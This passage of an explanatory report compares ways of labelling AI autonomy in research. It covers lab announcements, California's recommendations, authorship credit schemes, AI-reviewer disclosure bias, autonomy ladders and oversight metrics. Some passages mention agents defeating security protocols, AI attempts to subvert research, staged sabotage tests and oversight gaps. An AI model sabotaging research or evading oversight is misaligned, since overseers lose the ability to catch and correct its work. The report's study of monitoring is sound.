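This is good evidence that a company will act on a threshold before it is certain that a model has reached it. It also shows how much can depend on a model's classification. Researchers moved much of the computing power to models without the restriction, so wrongly classifying one of those models as "not critical" would have mattered more than before.

### OpenAI's research intern

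OpenAI had an incentive to find that its AI matched an intern. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, chief executive Sam Altman predicted in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026. On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal on time, "according to our measurements". Fortune (2026) also attributed the result to the company's own metrics.

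OpenAI's definition of a research intern sets no required success rate. It also allows human help, so the frequent interventions in longer tasks do not count against the system. In October, OpenAI's agents finished about a third of 4–8 hour tasks alone. Whether that would be a good result for a human intern depends on the assignments and the supervisor.

Readers can still learn from the announcement roughly what kind of work OpenAI gives to agents, and the report's other figures show that this work is now routine. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices. eWeek interprets the figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands over to agents, not how many researchers agents could replace.

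But the report does not compare the intern to the High safety threshold, so the announcement does not settle whether these agents meet it. Daily use is so common that most OpenAI researchers arguably have an AI assistant already, but it is unclear whether the assistant helps them as much as a mid-career engineer would. The word "intern" suggests that it does not, although few human interns are expected to do work that would take a skilled researcher several days.

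### California's recommendations

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations for strengthening the state's AI safety laws. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for them in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which referred to agents working together to defeat companies' security protocols. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the agency recommended requiring companies to report automation levels, the ratings Anthropic used for its 26% figure.

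*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the California governor's press release on the recommendations, describes this part of them more generally as "transparency into automated AI R&D". It also proposes giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its successors "without human input".

None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. It also quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI as saying that the recommendations included a ban on recursive self-improvement. The press release, however, describes a power to impose a cap, which is weaker than a ban because the state would still have to decide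 whether to use it.

"Without human input" would be a poor legal boundary if lawmakers took it literally. A company could let AI choose the experiments, write the code and analyse the results, and have an employee approve the final training run. That approval would count as human input even if the employee never rejected anything, so the research would fall outside the rule. A cap on research that is mostly led by AI would cover this case, but regulators would then depend on someone's judgment of when AI "leads".

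Reporting automation levels would help regulators anticipate changes, and it places little burden on a company as long as nothing else depends on the ratings. If a rating of 4 could lead to a cap, a company would have a reason to rate its borderline work 3. The state's other proposals could reduce this problem, since they would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Becerra said that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". To check automation levels, verifiers would need access to records of how people and agents divided the work, as well as to the finished model.

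### Four levels of credit

Scientific journals have to decide how a paper should acknowledge AI's contribution. Caparelli Piochi's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper presented at ICML in 2026, criticizes many policies for asking only whether the authors used AI. Under such policies, a grammar check and an AI-generated hypothesis require the same disclosure. The paper proposes four levels, each with a different form of credit.

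| Level | What the AI contributes | Example | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Tool | Carries out specified computations | AlphaFold | Citation or mention in the methods |
| 2: Assistant | Suggests or filters options; people decide | Brainstorming with a language model | Acknowledgement with details of the model |
| 3: Collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments; people validate them | AI co-scientists | Structured statement of the AI's contribution |
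| 4: Autonomous discoverer | Does the research from start to finish; the core findings are its own | Autonomous laboratories | Mandatory AI contributor section and statement of human accountability |

Caparelli Piochi argues that AI does not become an author at any level, because authorship requires accountability and an AI system cannot testify in a misconduct investigation or face professional sanctions. On this view, if AI made a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, the humans would be the authors and the AI would be listed in the contributor section, just as the prize for a discovery made with a telescope goes to the scientists who built it.

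If nobody can explain the AI's reasoning, the authors would instead be accountable for how they validated the result, for being honest about the limits of that validation and for deciding to publish. This part of the proposal is useful because authors can describe their checks even when they cannot explain the model.

The boundary between assistant and collaborator matters most. From level 3 upwards, authors would have to identify the system, describe its role, explain how people validated its work and list its known limitations. Named people would also have to take responsibility for specific parts of the research. An author who calls the AI an assistant can avoid these requirements by mentioning it in the acknowledgements.

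The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is hard to locate. Suppose a scientist asks a language model for 20 hypotheses and chooses the fourteenth. The AI suggested options and a person decided, which fits level 2. But the AI also generated the hypothesis and the person validated it, which fits level 3. Both descriptions are true, and the scientist would choose between them knowing that level 3 requires much more paperwork and gives away some of the credit.

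The scheme also assumes that autonomy, intellectual contribution and opacity of reasoning increase together. Project A, the overnight search for a catalyst, is a counterexample. It looks like an autonomous laboratory, but the AI did a great deal of trial and error on an idea that people supplied. A level 4 label would describe how the robots worked fairly accurately but greatly overstate the AI's part in the discovery.

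Caparelli Piochi recognizes that banning AI authorship without offering another form of credit encourages researchers to hide what AI did, and cites a survey of 416 researchers in which 37% used AI for manuscripts but only 14% disclosed it. It is less clear that the new forms of credit would change this, because an AI gains nothing from an acknowledgement and the human author still gives up credit for the idea. If funders rewarded people who build scientific AI, as proposed, those developers would have a reason to report more, but they might also be encouraged to choose too high a level.

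### A checklist that grades each stage

Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research done mainly by AI, asked for something more detailed. Authors had to grade AI's involvement separately in developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing the results, and writing the paper. There were four grades:

- A: people did at least 95% of the work
- B: people did most of it, with help from AI
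- C: AI did most of it, with help from people
- D: AI did at least 95%.

This checklist lets authors grade a hypothesis and a night of robotic experiments separately instead of giving both one label. Readers could then see that Project B received a high grade for its hypothesis and a low one for its experiments.

The grades still require authors to decide what counts as a share. If AI wrote 10,000 lines of code and a person found the one error that would have ruined the result, AI did well over 95% of the typing, but its share of what made the experiment work is much harder to estimate. The grades also don't record who approved the experiments or who could have stopped them.

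The organisers of this conference wanted AI to be the first author, so a paper that reported very little AI involvement would have looked out of place. Most authors have the opposite incentive, and at an ordinary conference the same authors might have reason to describe AI's role in the same work more modestly.

### How disclosure affects reviews

Ordinary conferences are also starting to ask for disclosure of AI use. From 2027, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, requires each submission to include a section listing the tasks AI was used for, such as implementing methods or interpreting results. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examines these sections in 160 submissions and tests whether changing them affects how AI models rate the papers.

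The researchers sorted the statements by the most that AI had done. One paper mentioned AI only as part of its method, and none of the 160 reported using no AI. Some statements were vague, though the study gives no count. "Assist with writing this paper", for example, could mean correcting grammar or helping with the research itself. They put each vague statement at the lowest level it could mean, so they may have undercounted papers at the agent level.

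Even a clear disclosure could be hard to classify. Many said that AI "assisted" or "helped", and Leysen and colleagues point out that these words could describe any share of the work. In their own disclosure, Claude "helped design the experiments", wrote the code, assisted with the analysis and drafted the text, while the authors supplied the core ideas and reviewed every step. This could be extensive research help or the work of an agent, depending on how much "helped" covers.

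For the experiment, they replaced the AI-use section in 150 of the submissions and left everything else unchanged. Six AI reviewers rated the papers on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google, and the other was Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible rating. The table compares the ratings with those for the same papers when the section reported no AI use.

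| Statement | What it says AI did | Real papers at this level | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Checked grammar and polished the text | 61 | −0.07 to +0.13 |
| Code | Wrote and revised code | 37 | −0.03 to +0.09 |
| Research help | Gave feedback on the design; implemented methods; analysed results | 37 | −0.05 to +0.05 |
| Agent | Planned and ran experiments; analysed results; drafted the text | 24 | −0.48 to +0.03 |
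| AI author | Everything | 0 | −4.12 to −0.22 |

Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research produced no statistically significant change in ratings. Every reviewer gave significantly lower ratings to papers supposedly written entirely by AI. The agent statement significantly lowered the ratings from Jev, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but not from the other three.

An average drop of less than half a point can matter when papers compete for a fixed number of places. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where one AI reviewer accepts the best 27.4% of papers and the statement on a single accepted paper changes from no AI to agent. Some papers would lose their place on a second review anyway, because reviewers are inconsistent. Beyond that, when Argon gave only a rating, the agent statement led it to reject another 16% of the papers it had accepted. When it wrote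 a review first, the figure was 8%. For Sonnet, the figures were 18% and 10%, although the 10% could be due to chance.

The study did not test human reviewers, who might respond differently, and real conferences use several reviewers and a chair. Each level had only one wording, so the study's reviewers may have reacted to particular phrases. The AI-author statement was the only one describing AI use that did not say the authors took responsibility for the paper, which might explain part of its effect.

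A reviewer could argue that it is reasonable to doubt experiments run by an agent, because agents make mistakes that people might miss. Leysen and colleagues reply that doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence, code and data more closely, but these reviewers lowered their ratings without checking any code or data. That is persuasive as a standard for reviewing, though a reviewer without time to check or access to the data might still treat the disclosure as useful information about how likely an error is.

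Authors have an incentive to understate what AI did. An author whose agent ran the experiments could write, without saying anything false, that AI "helped with experimental design and analysis". This would probably avoid a penalty from Jev, which did not significantly lower its rating for research help. Whether it would avoid one from Sonnet or Argon is less certain, because the study did not give them the research-help statement.

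Honest disclosure may already be rare. Leysen and colleagues cite an analysis of journals in early 2025 that found about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. They suggest that conferences could require a disclosure statement but hide it from AI reviewers, so that the use of AI is recorded and those reviewers can't penalize it. This would not help if human reviewers, readers or hiring committees also thought less of work done by agents.

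### Choosing a label for its consequences

Suppose an AI company's agent plans and runs experiments for a week, and a researcher looks at the results each evening. The company could announce that it has built an automated researcher, but state in its safety assessment that the agent cannot fully replace a junior employee because the agent never chose the question. The researcher could write in a conference paper that AI helped with the experiments. All three statements would be defensible, and each would suit whoever made it.

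Even honest people have to interpret words like "collaborator", "intern" and "fully automate", and when two interpretations are reasonable, they will tend to prefer the one that burdens them less. Attaching consequences to a label therefore makes it less reliable in borderline cases, where an overseer most needs it to be right.

Numbers and checklists are open to the same pressure. For example, a company could rate its work 3 instead of 4. But some claims are easier to disprove than others. If a company says that an agent could not start a training run without approval, an auditor with the logs can check. It is much harder to prove that an "assistant" was really a "collaborator".

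## What can replace or supplement a single role label?

Several researchers have proposed classifications based on approvals and logs, because claims about these are easier to check than claims about roles. Some keep ranked levels but define them by who controls the work. Others replace the single level with a profile that rates several kinds of autonomy separately, and still others measure autonomy and oversight directly. The tests for role labels also apply to each proposal: whether raters can observe the criteria, whether they agree, and whether the result changes when control changes.

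### Ladders based on control

Three scales describe how control is divided between people and AI without giving the AI a role label. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, defines five levels by who controls the workflow, carries out the tasks, validates the results and answers for them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines six levels by how much people intervene. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (Le Houx, 2026) proposes the BASE scale for large shared facilities such as neutron sources, where visiting scientists get an instrument for only 48 to 96 hours. Its levels depend on who moves the equipment and who interprets the data.

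| Level | *AutoResearch AI* | King | Le Houx (BASE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do all the research | AI does only the calculations or searches people request | People operate the instrument and interpret the data |
| 1 | AI helps with bounded tasks, such as summarising papers | AI does one bounded task | The instrument follows a fixed script |
| 2 | AI does substantial work; people verify and accept it | AI links several tasks; people intervene repeatedly | The system adjusts itself using simple signals, as in autofocus |
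| 3 | AI coordinates much of the research; people handle exceptions | AI chooses and runs experiments within a question and range that people set | The system interprets data as they arrive and looks for particular features |
| 4 | AI completes research without routine human involvement | AI forms its own subsidiary questions in a broad field that people define | The system plans work across many samples; people can veto |
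| 5 | (none) | AI identifies important problems and pursues them | The system forms and tests hypotheses without people |

The same laboratory can receive very different ratings on these scales. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses AI and robots to make inorganic materials. *AutoResearch AI* places it at level 2. Le Houx cites it as a demonstration of level 5, although the same paper later calls level 5 a "theoretical horizon". King doesn't rate it, but it seems to fit King's level 3. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, people at A-Lab set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next, so level 5 looks too high. If "what to test next" means individual experiments and not just target materials, level 3 may be too high as well.

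King argues that researchers should describe progress with one autonomy framework instead of several overlapping ones. A-Lab illustrates the problem, since the different levels assigned to it may reflect only different definitions. The same may be true of Adam, an early robot scientist that King helped to build. *AutoResearch AI* discusses Adam under level 1 because it automated selected parts of discovery in a structured setting. King describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously, by forming hypotheses and running physical experiments to test them.

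### Testing the three ladders

*AutoResearch AI* uses a "conservative placement rule" to resist hype, giving each system the lowest level consistent with what it has demonstrated. A system stays at level 2 as long as its results need routine human verification. This rule puts The AI Scientist at level 2, because people still have to judge whether its papers are valid and new. Feng and colleagues, who name levels after the user's role, had put the same system at their top level.

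One drawback of the rule is that it puts most of the interesting systems at level 2. The survey therefore splits that level into single-step execution, interactive workflows and pipelines. It discusses Robin under both interactive workflows and pipelines.

A more serious problem for an overseer is that a system can need verification and not get it. If a laboratory stopped checking The AI Scientist's papers, they would be no more credible than before, so the system would stay at level 2. The level reflects how much freedom a system has earned, so it would not change if people gave the system more.

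Le Houx's scale has the most measurable criterion, a limit on response time. It distinguishes autonomy from automation, so a robot that changes samples 100 times a second has no autonomy if it follows a fixed script. To reach level 3, a system has to interpret its measurements quickly enough to act on them. This is hard with X-rays because the raw data often mean little until a computer has reconstructed them. Le Houx requires the whole cycle of reading, sending, interpreting and responding to take at most a tenth of the time in which the sample changes noticeably.

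Suppose a crack grows by one micrometre per second and the instrument can resolve 100 nanometres. The crack then changes noticeably every 100 milliseconds, so the cycle must take less than 10 milliseconds. Sending one 100-megabyte image over a standard 10-gigabit network takes about 80 milliseconds. The system would miss its deadline and drop from level 3 to level 1.

An engineer can time this cycle, so raters should have little trouble agreeing on it. But it tests speed, so the same agent with the same permissions could be at level 3 while watching slow corrosion and at level 1 while watching a fast crack. A better network could also raise the agent's level without giving it more freedom. Control matters more at level 4, where people keep a veto. Le Houx thinks shared facilities should go no further than level 4, because an accident on one of their instruments would cost too much.

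Le Houx also proposes requiring an agent to pass a test on a simulated instrument before it can control a real one. This safeguard depends on what the agent will control, and a facility could adopt it without using the levels.

King's levels work best when control changes. King wants raters to base them on the interventions people actually made, "not marketing descriptions". Each project would keep a record of who selected the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, resolved failures, chose the analysis, interpreted the result and formulated the claim. If people began to intervene less, the record would show it and the level could rise.

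Raters would still need judgment to turn the record into a level of autonomy. King points out that replacing a bottle of reagent is not equivalent to supplying the decisive idea, so counting interventions is not enough. Two raters could easily disagree about how much weight to give an expert's instruction to "look at the outliers again" just before the AI made a discovery.

King would also report autonomy separately from capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk, since a single score could hide that a system was highly autonomous but scientifically weak, or capable but unsafe. This fixes a fault in several role-based classifications, which combine autonomy with other qualities in one label. Gao and colleagues' "scientist", for example, needs original ideas as well as freedom, whereas a system could reach level 5 on King's scale while producing only trivial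 work.

### Are they still ladders?

The three scales treat Projects A and B more consistently than the role labels did, and none of them ranks Project B above Project A. Project A, the overnight catalyst search, is level 3 on King's scale and probably level 2 on Le Houx's, since the system followed a simple signal, the speed of the reaction. Project B, the liver-disease hypothesis that people tested by hand, is level 2 at most on King's scale and level 0 on Le Houx's. *AutoResearch AI* would put Project A at level 2 and Project B at level 1 or 2.

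They agree largely because they give little weight to who thought of the question. On King's scale, an AI runs experiments by itself at level 3 and starts to form its own questions at level 4. The AI in Project B did some of the level 4 work without meeting the requirements of level 3. King's scale, like the role ladders, assumes that people hand over responsibilities in a fixed order.

The two projects differ in the kind of autonomy the AI has, so reporting capability and risk separately does not show the difference. Showing it requires splitting autonomy itself into parts.

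### Profiles

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 model has separate ratings for four functions. A cockpit warning system, for example, might rate high for gathering and analysing information but very low for choosing and carrying out an action, because it alerts the pilot to a problem and leaves the response to them.

Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, divide up authority instead. A metamodel is a template for describing how a team works, and theirs records whether each person or AI agent may do four things:

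- execute a task
- decompose it into smaller tasks
- initiate new tasks without being told to
- reconfigure the collaboration, for example by changing who takes part.

Here are both projects as profiles. The ratings involve some judgment, since neither model was designed for research projects like these.

| Model | What it rates | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Gathering information | High | Low |
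| | Analysing information | High | Medium: AI analysed the old data, people the new |
| | Choosing an action | High, within limits people set | Medium: AI proposed, people decided |
| | Carrying it out | High | None |
| Hasan and colleagues | Execution | Yes | No |
| | Decomposition | Yes | No: people decided whether to use its design |
| | Initiation | Yes, within the approved run | No |
| | Reconfiguration | No | No |

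An overseer can use the profiles to decide what to check without knowing which project was more autonomous overall. In Project A, the AI could start experiments and run them with nobody there, so the overseer should ask what the robots could do overnight and whether the chemists' limits ruled out dangerous mixtures. In Project B, the AI could not start anything, so the overseer should ask whether the scientists judged the hypothesis for themselves before they spent three months on it.

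But the comparison looks easier than it is, because Project A rates at least as high as Project B on every line. Neither model has a line for who thought of the question. King's record does, and there AI leads in Project B and people lead in Project A. A profile can therefore miss an important difference, as a label can, if it has no line for that difference.

Hasan and colleagues' profile is fairly easy to observe, because someone usually has to configure an agent's authority before it can work. The profile also changes with the task. They illustrate this with a tool in which several AI agents help a user decide what a new piece of software should do. When the team drafts the requirements, the developer and tester agents only advise another agent. When the team ranks the requirements, both produce rankings that count towards the result, so their authority increases, which a single label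 for each agent would not show.

An AI can have influence without authority, though. In Anthropic's coin-flip study, the analysts had all the authority but still followed the agent on most decisions. The AI in Project B had no authority over the experiment, yet it determined what a laboratory did for three months.

Hasan and colleagues also reduce their profile to five levels, from "passive tool" to "autonomous orchestrator". The profile's four yes-or-no answers can combine in 16 ways, but the levels cover only four of them because the two lowest levels have identical answers. For example, no level fits an AI that divides a study into experiments and assigns them to human technicians, because it has authority over decomposition and initiation but not execution. This arrangement is quite plausible in a laboratory without robots, so the profile is worth keeping even when someone also wants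 a level.

### Reading the code

A rater can avoid some of these judgments by looking at how developers built an agent. Cihon and colleagues rated their ten AutoGen applications this way, scoring each as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. Two attributes, the actions an application can take and the environment it runs in, concern its possible impact. The other three concern oversight: how the application's agents interact, whether they consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they are doing.

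For most attributes, the raters looked for particular settings. One setting determines whether the application runs code inside a container, a sealed-off environment that protects the rest of the computer. Another limits how many rounds of conversation the agents can have.

The results include two systems, GPT-Academic and AutoTx, that no single scale could rank without weighting their attributes. GPT-Academic always consults a person, but it can run arbitrary code in an unrestricted environment, and its agents can interact without a fixed end. AutoTx never consults a person, but it runs in a container, can use only preconfigured tools, and limits the number of rounds its agents have. Which system needs closer supervision depends on whether the person GPT-Academic consults is paying attention.

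The raters agreed fairly well about how agents interact (a kappa of 0.67) and about the environment (0.60). Even with the code in front of them, they agreed less about visibility (0.47) and least about actions, which cover some of what an overseer most needs to know. Visibility was hard to rate because a log that helps a developer find a bug may be useless to an ordinary user.

Code inspection is inexpensive, and it is safe because nobody has to run the agent. It also detects a change in control as soon as a developer changes a setting. But it misses behaviour that appears only in use, and it cannot determine how much a need for approval reduces an agent's autonomy. For example, the setting for consulting a person does not distinguish an agent that needs approval after every mouse click from one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information. Cihon and colleagues ask whether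 the first agent is less autonomous than the second.

Watching the agent at work could fill some of this gap. Lassiter and Bent, following Feng and colleagues, recommend measuring how much user involvement an agent requests. Requests are easy to count, but the count would need some interpretation, since an agent might ask for little help because it needs little or because it fails to detect its own mistakes.

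### Measuring oversight as well as automation

Everything so far describes the AI or its permissions. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for AI companies, several of which describe the people. They distinguish the extent of automation from three aspects of oversight. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs, oversight capacity is how much an organisation can provide, and oversight achieved is how much it actually provides. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

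Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 pieces of work a week that need human review, but staff review only 300, leaving a gap of 700. If the agents double their output and staff still review 300, the gap grows to 1,700, although nobody's role has changed. But if better models make fewer mistakes, so that only 500 of the 2,000 pieces need review, the gap shrinks to 200. More automation can therefore make oversight better or worse, and an automation level alone would not show which.

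The table lists half of the metrics, with Chan and colleagues' estimates of how feasible they are and how sensitive the information would be.

| Metric | What it tracks | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing's share of R&D spending | Extent of automation | High | Moderate |
| How researchers spend their time | Extent of automation; oversight achieved | Moderate | Low to moderate |
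| Share of staged sabotage attempts that the company catches | Oversight capacity | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work, by how closely people reviewed it | Oversight achieved; oversight demand | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| AI's attempts to subvert real research | Oversight demand | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Actions AI may take, and the approval each needs | Extent of automation; oversight demand | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
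| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Extent of automation; oversight achieved and demand | Low to moderate | High |

These metrics can detect when a scientist stops reading an agent's proposals before approving them, which most other schemes miss. The agent's code and permissions stay the same, and King's record still has a human name beside each approval. But the scientist spends less time on review, and colleagues may start to find more defects in approved work.

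No single metric is reliable enough to use alone. A scientist might spend less time on review after getting better at it, and computing's share of spending might rise because chips became more expensive. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work increased, that would be more worrying than either change alone. Apollo Research's proposals, such as planting flaws to see who catches them, would fit well with these metrics.

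### What the alternatives cost

All this takes far more work than choosing a label. A survey that rated 100 systems on the eight lines of the profile table would need 800 ratings, many of them about approvals that developers never describe in their papers. Published work was enough for Ferreira da Silva and colleagues to place the whole field on a three-level ladder, but it isn't enough to fill in Chan and colleagues' metrics. Outsiders could estimate only a few of those, such as the number of researchers at a company.

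The extra detail also makes comparison harder. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may define tasks and defects differently, and that one company's "human review" may be a quick glance while another's is a detailed audit. Even within one company, trends will be harder to follow because research changes so quickly that the categories will need updating. A shared standard would help, but it would have to be specific enough to be informative while still suiting companies that organise their research differently.

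The metric in the table that bears most directly on who makes the big decisions is the one companies would least like to share, because it could reveal their strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures confidentially to governments or auditors, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. The public could learn from such totals roughly how fast automation was advancing, but not which company had stopped checking its agents' work. A brief public summary of what each company allows its AI to do would be more useful for that. Stating that AI cannot change production code by itself, for example, would reveal very little about a company's strategy.

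Companies can also game these measures. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. It could add an approval step that nobody takes seriously, or split a large training run into several small ones that agents may start without permission. Under King's scheme, a laboratory that wanted a more impressive level could record an expert's crucial correction as routine maintenance. Collecting the data independently and comparing different measures would make this harder. For example, if a company reports that humans carefully review everything, but its researchers spend only ten minutes a day on review, it will have trouble explaining the discrepancy.

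A simpler compromise is to keep the label and add a sentence or two. The chemists in Project A could write: "An AI agent chose and ran 400 experiments overnight within limits we set. It needed no approval between experiments, and nobody reviewed the results until morning." The scientists in Project B could write: "AI proposed the hypothesis and the experiment. We decided to run it, did all the laboratory work and analysed the data ourselves." These sentences don't need a rating system, and they can be checked against a laboratory's records.

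### When a label is enough

A single role label is enough for many purposes. Mislabelling a borderline case does little harm in a roadmap for a whole field, such as the one by Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, in a library catalogue, or in the opening line of a news story, as long as readers who need more detail can find it.

A label can be enough for a decision about supervision if its definition settles the question. For example, a manager who only wants to know whether an AI might start an experiment overnight can rely on Zimmer and colleagues' label "typist".

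The need for a profile also depends on the stakes. If a student uses AI to plan experiments on a laptop and the worst outcome is a wasted afternoon, a profile probably isn't worth the time it takes to fill in. If the same AI could order chemicals or start a large training run, someone should write down what it may do without approval and who will review the results.
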